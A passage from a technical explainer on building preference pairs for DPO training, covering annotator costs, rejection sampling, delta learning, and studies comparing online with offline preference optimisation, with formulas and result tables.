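Suppose the four responses have combined scores of 3.1, 2.8, 2.0 and 1.4, and the top response has a shorter answer than the bottom one. If the second response's answer is long enough, that response becomes the chosen one instead. The gap between its score and the bottom score is 2.8 − 1.4 = 1.4, so the pair stays in the dataset.

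The length rule leaves only pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, so a model could match every label by learning to write longer answers.

Larger projects put more work into the prompts. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers used 200,000 prompts and removed any that overlapped with their evaluation tests. Long reasoning responses take a lot of compute to generate, so they first compared prompt mixtures using ordinary short responses, then reused the three best (*Olmo 3*). They also tuned the dataset size, because stopping early gave better models.

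### Annotators compared

Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, while a judgment from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. But GPT-4o's scores for the Tülu 3 preference data cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or nearly 4 cents each, according to Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. At Lambert's prices, human preferences for the same prompts would have cost $271,000 to $2.7 million or more.

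| Annotator | Cost of one more label | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Person | $1 to $10 or more | Disagreement with other people, fatigue |
| Reward model | A small fraction of a cent | Bad scores on text unlike its training data |
| Prompted language model | Up to a few cents | Favouring long answers, a position in the prompt, or its own writing |
| The policy itself | Computing time only | Sharing the misconceptions behind the response |
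| Automatic checker | Almost nothing for maths, more for code | Accepting a right answer reached by bad reasoning, rejecting an unusual format |

Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. Noise averages out over many pairs, but a consistent bias does not, so a model trained on more pairs learns the bias more thoroughly. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel one of their datasets, the resulting model wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a model trained on the original labels. The rule is rough because people have biases too. For example, the human preference for SLiC-HF's summaries over PPO's mostly disappeared when the summaries were matched for length.

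Automatic checkers are the most reliable annotators where they apply. The maths checker in *Olmo 3* cleans up the final answer, compares it with the reference answer using an algebra program, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Checking code is harder because the tests themselves may be wrong. *Olmo 3* ran model-written solutions against model-written tests, kept the problems whose solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed.

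Combining human and model annotators can work better than using only one kind. Lambert cites studies that got the best results by sending difficult comparisons to people and most of the others to a model. The large laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, so there is little public evidence about its value.

### Selecting two responses from many

When the annotator gives scores, the usual rule is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. This produces a clear contrast but also selects for the annotator's mistakes. If scores are normally distributed and half their variance is error, then on average half of the top response's lead over the mean score is also error. Drawing more candidates increases the lead without changing that proportion.

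The Tülu 3 developers used a milder rule, pairing the best response with a random lower-scoring one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments by Khaki and colleagues in which this worked about as well as pairing the best with the worst. By contrast, Geng and Lambert report that Olmo 3's developers eventually chose the worst response as the rejected one and deliberately included weak models in the pool.

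A right-or-wrong checker scores all correct responses the same, so developers draw one correct and one incorrect response at random, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for maths. Unlike picking the top-scoring correct answer, random drawing makes each correct solution the chosen response about as often as the policy writes it, so the data doesn't favour one style over another.

Rejection sampling optimization (RSO), from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), is based on a statistical argument. DPO estimates the optimal policy, so the best pairs to learn from are pairs that this policy would write. Nobody can sample from it directly, but a reward model makes it possible to imitate its samples. The procedure draws many responses from the SFT model and keeps each one with probability

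$$e^{(r(x,y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates. In the running example, with a beta of 1, RSO keeps every A, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the Cs. The SFT model writes them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the surviving responses are A, B and C in proportions of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. These are exactly the probabilities of the optimal policy. The reward model then ranks the survivors in pairs, and an ordinary ranking loss does the rest.

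In this example, 42% of the samples are kept. With a beta of 0.1, practically only A is kept, so four out of five samples are discarded, and the proportion is far higher if the best response is rare. The paper's experiments drew 64 candidates per prompt and kept eight. RSO also depends heavily on the reward model, which determines both which samples are kept and which of those are labeled as preferred. Because most bad responses are discarded before the loss is computed, the policy gets fewer examples of what to avoid than it would from pairing the best response with the worst.

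### Prompts where every answer is right or every answer is wrong

When a checker gives every answer to a prompt the same mark, the answers can't form a preference pair, so the prompt is usually dropped. In its reinforcement learning stage, *Olmo 3* discarded groups of answers with identical rewards and kept sampling until the batch was full. For the 7B model, it also removed easy prompts in advance by generating eight answers to each and dropping the prompt if more than 62.5% (at least six) were correct.

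This filter removes prompts that the model always solves but keeps prompts that it never solves. Keeping them makes sense in online training because the model may improve enough to solve them later. A fixed dataset of pairs cannot recover such problems later, so it loses the ones where the model has most to learn.

When every answer to a prompt is wrong, sampling more answers can help. If each answer has a 10% chance of being correct, going from eight answers to 32 cuts the share of groups with no correct answer from 43% to 3%. A developer can also take a correct solution from a stronger model, but the data is then partly off-policy. Another option is to prefer the less wrong answer. Geng and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues in which both responses in every pair were wrong but the chosen one was closer to the truth, and models still improved on tasks such as writing biographies.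 When every answer is right, the preference has to be based on something else, such as clarity or brevity, which a maths checker can't judge.

### Getting more from a small human-labelled set

The standard way to expand a set of a few thousand human comparisons is to fit a reward model to them and use it to label as many new responses as the developer has the budget to generate. RSO and iterative DPO both do this.

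*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta, used the model being trained to grade its own responses, instead of a separate reward model. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on about 3,200 human-written exchanges and about 1,600 examples of grading a response. The model then wrote four responses to each of a set of new, machine-written prompts and graded them out of five, following written criteria. The highest- and lowest-graded responses to each prompt formed a pair, and the model was trained on these pairs with DPO. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%, although the new pairs contained no grading examples.

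Language models tend to favour their own writing, but this does little harm here because the same model wrote all four candidates. The bigger problem is that the model has the same gaps in knowledge when it grades as when it writes. If it has learned a false date, it will write that date in a response and then grade the response as accurate. Repeated rounds can make such errors worse.

Preference distillation gets more out of the human-labelled pairs without adding any. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, first fit a reward model to the pairs, then ask it how likely each chosen response was to win. If $\hat p$ is that probability, DPO trains on a soft label

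$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

in place of a certain win, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. The push on the margin becomes $\beta\,(t - \sigma(\beta m))$, which reaches zero when $\beta m = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a 60% chance and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Then $t$ is 0.8, and the margin stops growing when $\beta m$ reaches 1.39. With an ordinary label it would never stop.

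The reward model has seen only the same pairs, so it cannot add information, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They think it helps because it fits the preferences better. When they flipped labels at random in one test, a policy trained by DPO memorised the flipped labels, but a reward model of the same size stayed at chance because its output layer is much simpler. The soft labels therefore contain less of the noise. The result also supports Dong and colleagues' conjecture that reward models generalise better than policies.

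In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human taste, and the policy was Pythia 2.8B. Win rates are averages over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's chosen responses:

| | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| Preference distillation | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
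| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

With clean labels, distillation closes only half of the gap to iterative DPO, so Zhang and colleagues are generous in calling the two comparable. Distillation compares better when the labels are noisy. Iterative DPO trains on the responses that a reward model scores highest and lowest, and when that reward model has learned from labels with 45% noise, the policy ends up far worse than one trained on the same labels directly. Distillation is therefore a sensible choice when human labels are few and unreliable. On larger models its advantage over DPO was small, 17.6% against 15.1% on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral 7B and 19.3% against 18.2% for Llama 3 8B.

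### Does the chosen or the rejected response matter more?

A developer with a limited budget could spend it on improving the chosen responses or on making the rejected ones more informative. Pan and colleagues address this choice by studying what DPO converges to when the labels follow no particular preference model. Suppose that, for each prompt, the chosen response is drawn from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected response is drawn independently from a distribution $\pi_l$.

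Take any two responses $a$ and $b$. The dataset has $a$ beating $b$ with frequency $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ beating $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards match the odds between these two outcomes:

$$\beta\,[h(a) - h(b)] = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

For this to hold for every pair of responses, the policy must be

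$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO raises the probability of responses that are chosen more often than they are rejected, and a small beta strengthens this effect.

The formula is exact when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, because the independence assumption then holds. When an annotator instead ranks two samples from the same model, the formula is only approximate, because whether a response wins depends on its opponent. In the running example, with pairs sampled from the reference model, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.44, 0.45 and 0.11, while the true optimum is 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10.

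Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. To test this, they started from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B and had a 27-billion-parameter reward model rank five responses to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. The benchmarks include GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

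| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 76.8 | 46.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 62.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 59.4 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 58.7 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 61.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |

Changing the chosen response moves the AlpacaEval 2 score by nearly 11 points, while changing the rejected one moves it by 3. But a better chosen response also widens the gap in quality between the two, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the effects. Better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points when the gap was held nearly constant, while a wider gap added only about 1 point when the chosen responses were identical.

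This is strong evidence for AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the general quality of an answer, but much weaker evidence for maths. All the trained models score between 78.6 and 80.8 on GSM8K, and those trained on low-quality chosen responses score no worse than those trained on medium-quality ones.

### Online DPO with fixed chosen responses

Pan and colleagues also analyse a hybrid in which the chosen responses are fixed, perhaps written by experts, and the current policy generates the rejected ones during training. They show that this is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses. In the DPO gradient, the terms for the chosen and rejected responses share the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is small. The rejected responses are sampled from the policy, and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over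 such samples is zero because probabilities sum to one. Their term therefore vanishes on average, leaving the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. The next term in the approximation acts as a weak KL penalty.

The experimental results are consistent with the theory. When trained on UltraFeedback, this hybrid scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 79.7 on GSM8K, while plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses scored 35.8 and 79.5.

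The result does not apply to online DPO in general. In Guo and colleagues' loop, the policy generates both responses and the annotator chooses the preferred one, so there is no fixed set of good answers to imitate. The approximation also becomes less accurate as training proceeds, because $\sigma(-\beta m)$ falls further below one half as the margin grows.

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the rejected half can still contribute. Offline DPO with the best responses as chosen and the worst as rejected scored 62.2 on TruthfulQA, compared with 58.0 for the hybrid and 57.1 for fine-tuning. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 77.4, compared with 74.5 for the hybrid and 74.1 for fine-tuning. The policy apparently learned something from other models' bad responses that it did not learn from its own samples.

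### Delta learning: weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Preference training can improve a model even when the chosen responses come from a slightly weaker one. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train the supervised Tülu 3 8B model on such pairs. The chosen responses came from Llama 3.2 3B, which scores 75.7% on GSM8K, and the rejected ones from Llama 3.2 1B, which scores 44.4%. Training raised the Tülu model's score from 76.0% to 81.5%.

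Geng and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning on either model's responses from the same data lowered the student's score, to 70.3% in one case and 46.4% in the other. The 46.4% almost certainly comes from training on the 1B model's responses, since it is so close to that model's own score.

They call the principle delta learning, because the student learns from the difference between two responses and not from the quality of either. It needs no judge, as the larger model's response always counts as the chosen one. Averages over 11 benchmarks show the same effect:

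| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, 22 models judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the Tülu 3 data is too small to mean much, but even a tie is impressive. Generating the chosen responses with a 3B model cut the computation for data generation to about 6% of the original, and the pairs didn't need a judge. Relabelling the best dataset with GPT-4o changed about a fifth of the labels and gave an average of 62.9, so the size rule's mistakes had little effect on the results.

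Two controls show that the direction of the difference between paired responses causes the gain. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer when prompted to include them. Afterward it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1, while training on pairs with three headings in both answers produced 6.1. In the other control, Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own responses over those of the smaller 3B model. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2.

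The gain depends on how much better the chosen responses are than the rejected ones. Across 21 combinations of Qwen 2.5 models, results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, then levelled off. Two combinations, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse than before training. In both, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell together. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is most harmful when even the rejected responses are much better than the student's own, since training then lowers the probability of good answers.

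### Do the two findings conflict?

They conflict less than their summaries suggest, and the formula from Pan and colleagues helps explain why. Delta pairs meet its independence assumption exactly, because separate models write the chosen and rejected responses. The formula depends on the ratio between the two distributions and does not require the chosen responses to be better than the student's.

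Suppose the student is the reference model from the running example, and the pairs come from two weaker models:

| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Model writing chosen responses | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Model writing rejected responses | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | |
| Student after DPO, beta of 1 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
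| Student after perfect imitation of chosen | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.25 |

The better of the two weak models writes A three times as often as the worse one, so DPO makes A more likely, even though both write it less often than the student does. Pan and colleagues say it is unreasonable to expect a policy much better than its chosen responses. In their example, the rejected responses come from the reference model and beta is 1, so DPO reproduces the chosen distribution exactly. But a weaker source of rejected responses, or a beta below 1, can take the policy past the chosen distribution.

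Their experiments also include an example of delta learning. Training the student on pairs with a low-quality response as the chosen one and the worst response as the rejected one raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8 and its GSM8K score from 76.8 to 79.3.

Two studies disagree about how much the quality of the chosen responses matters. Geng and colleagues found that it matters while those responses are worse than the student's own and makes little difference after that. Pan and colleagues found steady gains up to the best responses available. The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement, because Pan and colleagues' gains are largest on AlpacaEval 2, which is one of the 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average. Better chosen responses look worthwhile for a developer who cares about conversational quality, but for maths a clear difference between the chosen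 and rejected responses seems to be enough.

### Olmo 3's pairs and the limits of delta learning

The Olmo 3 developers used delta learning partly because few open models at the time published their reasoning, which made it hard to collect and judge responses from a varied pool of models. For the reasoning version, Qwen3 32B generated every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers filtered the chosen responses for unwanted topics and mentions of another model's identity, but left the rejected ones unfiltered because they thought a wrong answer might provide a useful contrast. The identity filter addressed a problem that Geng and Lambert recall, in which models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

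The developers combined both methods for the version without long reasoning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the resulting dataset has 125,000 delta pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

DPO will copy any consistent difference between the two source models, including those where the larger model is worse. In Geng and colleagues' safety tests, training a student to prefer Qwen 3B's responses over Qwen 1.5B's lowered its resistance to one set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 87.7% to 62.3%. Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B on that test, so the student may have learned this weakness from the pairs. Training on the Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 68.7%, so the prompts probably contributed as well. The increase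 in sycophantic agreement after Olmo 3's DPO stage could have a similar cause.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why a single pair of models is risky. Suppose a fraction $p_c$ of the chosen responses has some superficial feature, such as bullet points, and a fraction $p_r$ of the rejected ones does. Somebody who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

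$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose a larger model always writes the chosen response and a smaller one always writes the rejected response. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, then picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce this accuracy, because the same model always writes the chosen response. In a pool of many models, a model that often uses bullet points sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points predict the choice much less accurately.

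To test delta learning, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a judged preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B and had pairs of models write new responses to them. The original data raised the 1B model's average score by 4.8 points, while the new data lowered it by 0.1 on average across several pairs. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained on responses from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B than on the original data. Using more than two models to write the responses, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models trained.

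This contradicts Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of the judged data on both Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Some of Curci and colleagues' pairs, such as OLMo 2 32B over 7B, trained a 1B student on responses from two much stronger models, which Geng and colleagues had already found harmful. That can't explain every result, because many of the failures used Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected model and students several times its size. Until somebody runs both recipes on the same students and prompts, a mixture like Olmo 3's is safer than relying on one pair of models.

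## How much online training gains, and when it does not

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 finished building their preference pairs before DPO began. Resampling during training takes more compute, so a developer needs to know how much it improves the model. A clean measurement needs two runs that use the same starting model, prompts, loss and annotator, and differ only in the source or age of the responses. In most published comparisons something else differs too, which has a large effect on the reported gain.

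### Early results on summaries and dialogue

Guo and colleagues asked human raters to compare online and offline versions of three losses. On summaries of Reddit posts, the online version won about two-thirds of the comparisons on average, and most of the rest were ties. They also tested DPO on two sets of dialogues. Quality scores are out of five:

| | Online wins (%) | Ties (%) | Offline wins (%) | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
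|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 64 | 29 | 8 | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| IPO, summaries | 65 | 31 | 4 | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| SLiC, summaries | 71 | 27 | 2 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| DPO, helpfulness | 59 | 21 | 20 | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60 | 36 | 4 | 4.41 | 3.57 |

With Gemini Pro as the judge, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model on summaries dropped sharply at around 3,500 updates, and online DPO overtook it only after about 4,000. The human raters compared the best checkpoint from each run, so their ratings don't simply reflect that late drop.

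A bigger problem with the comparison is that people labelled the offline pairs, while PaLM 2-L labelled the online ones. When Guo and colleagues switched to an annotator the same size as the policy, the online model's summaries scored 3.41, against 3.46 for offline DPO. The two-thirds figure therefore measures the combined effect of fresh samples and a strong annotator. The small annotator's result is still respectable, since its labels on fresh responses did about as well as human labels on old ones.

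In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 2B with an open reward model as the only annotator. They sampled the offline pairs from the model's SFT version and gave every run the same total number of pairs. Offline DPO produced summaries that beat the human-written reference 72.0% of the time. Splitting the pairs into two rounds, and sampling the second round's responses from the partly trained model, raised this to 80.2%. On helpfulness dialogues, the extra round raised the win rate from 82.2% to 89.1%.

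Ordinary online DPO, with new pairs at each of hundreds of updates, reached only 77.2% on summaries, while BPO reached 80.2% with two rounds of labelling. One difference is that BPO also changes the reference model, replacing it with a copy of the policy whenever the policy writes new responses. Doing this at every update gave 89.5%, so on summaries fresh samples added 5 points and the moving reference another 12. On helpfulness, fresh samples added 8 points and the moving reference 3. The paper has no run with two labelling rounds and a fixed reference, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the headline gain from 72.0% to 80.2%.

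A moving reference also weakens the pull towards the original model, much as a smaller beta would. Xu, Li and colleagues checked whether the refreshed reference helped only because it was a better model. Online DPO still did worse than BPO when they gave it a fully trained model as its fixed reference. But they kept beta at 0.1 throughout, so they did not test a fixed reference with a smaller beta. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also scored the final outputs, so the win rates measure how well each policy learned that model's preferences.

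### From offline to online on Llama 3.1 8B

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, sampled the offline pairs from that model, and varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generator. They also trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, for comparison.

The maths runs drew on a pool of more than 261,000 problems with known answers, and an automatic checker marked the responses. Each figure below is the average accuracy over 50 sampled solutions per problem:

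| | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO gains roughly half as much as online DPO on Math500 (6.3 points versus 11.3) and NuminaMath (2.5 versus 5.7). The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points on Math500 and about half a point on NuminaMath. On AMC23 they are 4 to 7 points, too large to separate the trained models.

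Refreshing the generator matters, but it does not have to happen at every update. The run with 100 updates between refreshes did as well as the run that refreshed at every update, and the intervals between them showed no trend. Using a larger $s$ to generate in parallel therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy. GRPO matched online DPO, and raising its group size above eight brought no improvement.

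Besides using newer samples, the semi-online and online maths runs updated the reference model along with the generator, and some of the 5-point advantage on Math500 could come from the extra freedom this gave the generator. The advantage does not depend on a judge's preferences, because a checker marks each answer right or wrong in both training and testing.

For open-ended tasks, Lanchantin and colleagues used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the best and worst formed the pair. Here the reference stayed fixed in every run. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results:

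| | $s$ | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

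Online DPO leads offline DPO by 12 to 30 points, a much larger gap than in maths. The semi-online runs again come close to online DPO, with one exception. Refreshing every ten updates gave 43.0 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, 7 points below online DPO and only 5 above offline DPO. GRPO trails online DPO in three columns and leads in the fourth.

Repetition probably accounts for much of the difference between chat and maths. The chat runs made 1,500 updates on only 1,000 prompts, or about 47 passes. Online training writes new responses on each pass, so it could use up to 47,000 different pairs, while offline training with one best-and-worst pair per prompt would repeat the same 1,000. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts, which limits the damage from overfitting, but the online runs still had many more judgments to learn from. When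 Xu, Li and colleagues held the number of pairs constant and fixed the reference, online DPO gained 5 points on summaries and 8 on helpfulness. The chat result thus shows how much online training gains when prompts are scarce and judgments are easy to obtain, but it is weaker evidence of the value of one fresh pair compared with one old pair.

The chat scores also overstate the model's overall improvement. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online-trained 8B model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while Llama 3.1 70B without this training scored 43.5. But the training cut the 8B model's Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, compared with 67.2% for the 70B model. When trained on both chat and maths prompts, the 8B model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2. Lanchantin and colleagues did not report maths scores for the offline chat model, so the chat prompts and reward model may cause the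 loss whether training is online or offline.

### When a model's own responses are the wrong data

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, even the offline pairs came from the model being trained. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether such pairs are better than pairs from other models. They compared static pairs, taken from the responses of UltraFeedback's pool of models, with on-policy pairs, each made of two responses sampled from the current model on the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both sets.

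They trained three models for two rounds of DPO, with every combination of data. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static pairs | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
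| Own, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained about three times as much from its own responses as from the static pairs (9.5 points against 3.1). Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from the static pairs (5.6 against 12.7), and Phi-2 got worse by 1.6 points. The Phi-2 result is the least certain of the three. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points if each comparison counts as a win or a loss, and Phi-2's drop is only about twice that.

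Zephyr is the most informative case because the better choice of training data changed between rounds. Training on its own responses was a poor choice at the start, but after a round on static pairs it added 12.5 points, against 3.0 for more static pairs. Training on static pairs first and its own responses second gave 33.3, while the reverse order gave 22.2.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about the annotator's preferences. It rarely generates a very good response, so training on rankings of its own samples improves it little, and it needs varied examples from other sources. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model generates good responses fairly often and benefits more from high-quality data. Llama 3 started in the second stage because it had been through extensive preference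 training before the experiment, while Phi-2 remained in the first stage throughout.

To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of who wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on response pairs written by Llama 3. These responses won 59% of comparisons against the chosen responses in the static pairs, but the two responses in each pair were more alike than in the static pairs. In the first round, training on the Llama 3 pairs added 5.4 points, almost the same as training on Zephyr's own pairs. After a round on static pairs, training on the Llama 3 pairs added 8.6 points.

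This supports the idea that Zephyr first needed pairs with a larger contrast. Diversity is measured here as the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, which is closer to the contrast within a pair than to variety in the usual sense. Response quality explains less of the gain in the second stage. Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points, 4 more than Llama 3's, even though Llama 3 had the higher AlpacaEval 2 score at that point (24.6 against 20.8). Zephyr seems to have benefited from learning from its own responses in some way beyond their quality.

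Answer length may also be part of the explanation. The SFT version of Zephyr wrote answers averaging 824 characters. Training on static pairs raised the average to 1,903, while training on its own responses raised it only to 1,278. A model that writes short answers can't easily learn to write full ones from its own samples. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long text, but a longer answer can also be more useful.

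**Testing for the stage.** Sun and colleagues offer a cheap test for which data to use:

1. Take a set of prompts, and have the current model write two responses to each.
2. Compare each of these with each of the two responses in the static dataset, using the preference model that will label the training data. This gives four comparisons per prompt.
3. Count how often the model's own responses win. If they win more than half of the comparisons, train on the model's own responses. Otherwise, use the static pairs.

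The justification starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, whose log-probabilities reproduce the annotator's preferences:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x) - \log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

Under Bradley–Terry preferences, $\pi_G$ is proportional to $e^{r}$. In the running example, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The better source of data is the one whose probabilities rank responses more like $\pi_G$ does. Nobody knows the probabilities that a pool of models assigns to responses, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other's. Under that assumption, a source's agreement with $\pi_G$ equals the share of comparisons it wins.

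The test used 2,000 prompts, and Sun and colleagues estimate its cost at 3.2% of one pass of training. Llama 3's responses won 62% of comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round on static pairs, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, in line with its change of needs. (The paper's printed formula for this score has the two counts the wrong way round, but the reported values fit the procedure only when read as the model's own share.)

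Sun and colleagues later added Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B. Across the five models, with three starting points each, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. It failed on Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, where Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons but static pairs worked better. With SLiC-HF instead of DPO, the test was right in eight of nine cases, though in one of the eight the difference was a tenth of a point. In the ninth, Llama 3 trained on static pairs and then on its own responses fell from 28.9 to 12.7.

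These cases amount to fewer independent tests than their number, because only Zephyr ever crossed the 50% line. For the other four models, any rule that trained strong models on their own data and weak ones on static data would have done equally well. Sun and colleagues point out that the answer also depends on the dataset and the preference model. A policy that passes the test against a mediocre dataset can fail it against an excellent one.

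Their results are compatible with those of Lanchantin and colleagues, although the headline claims conflict. Sun and colleagues sampled "on-policy" pairs once, at the start of each round of about 480 updates, so on the scale of $s$ their first round is offline whichever pairs they use. They measured the effect of the initial shift, while Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of the gradual one. Neither group tested whether Zephyr or Phi-2 would have gained from frequent resampling from the start.

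### Differences between tasks, and mixtures

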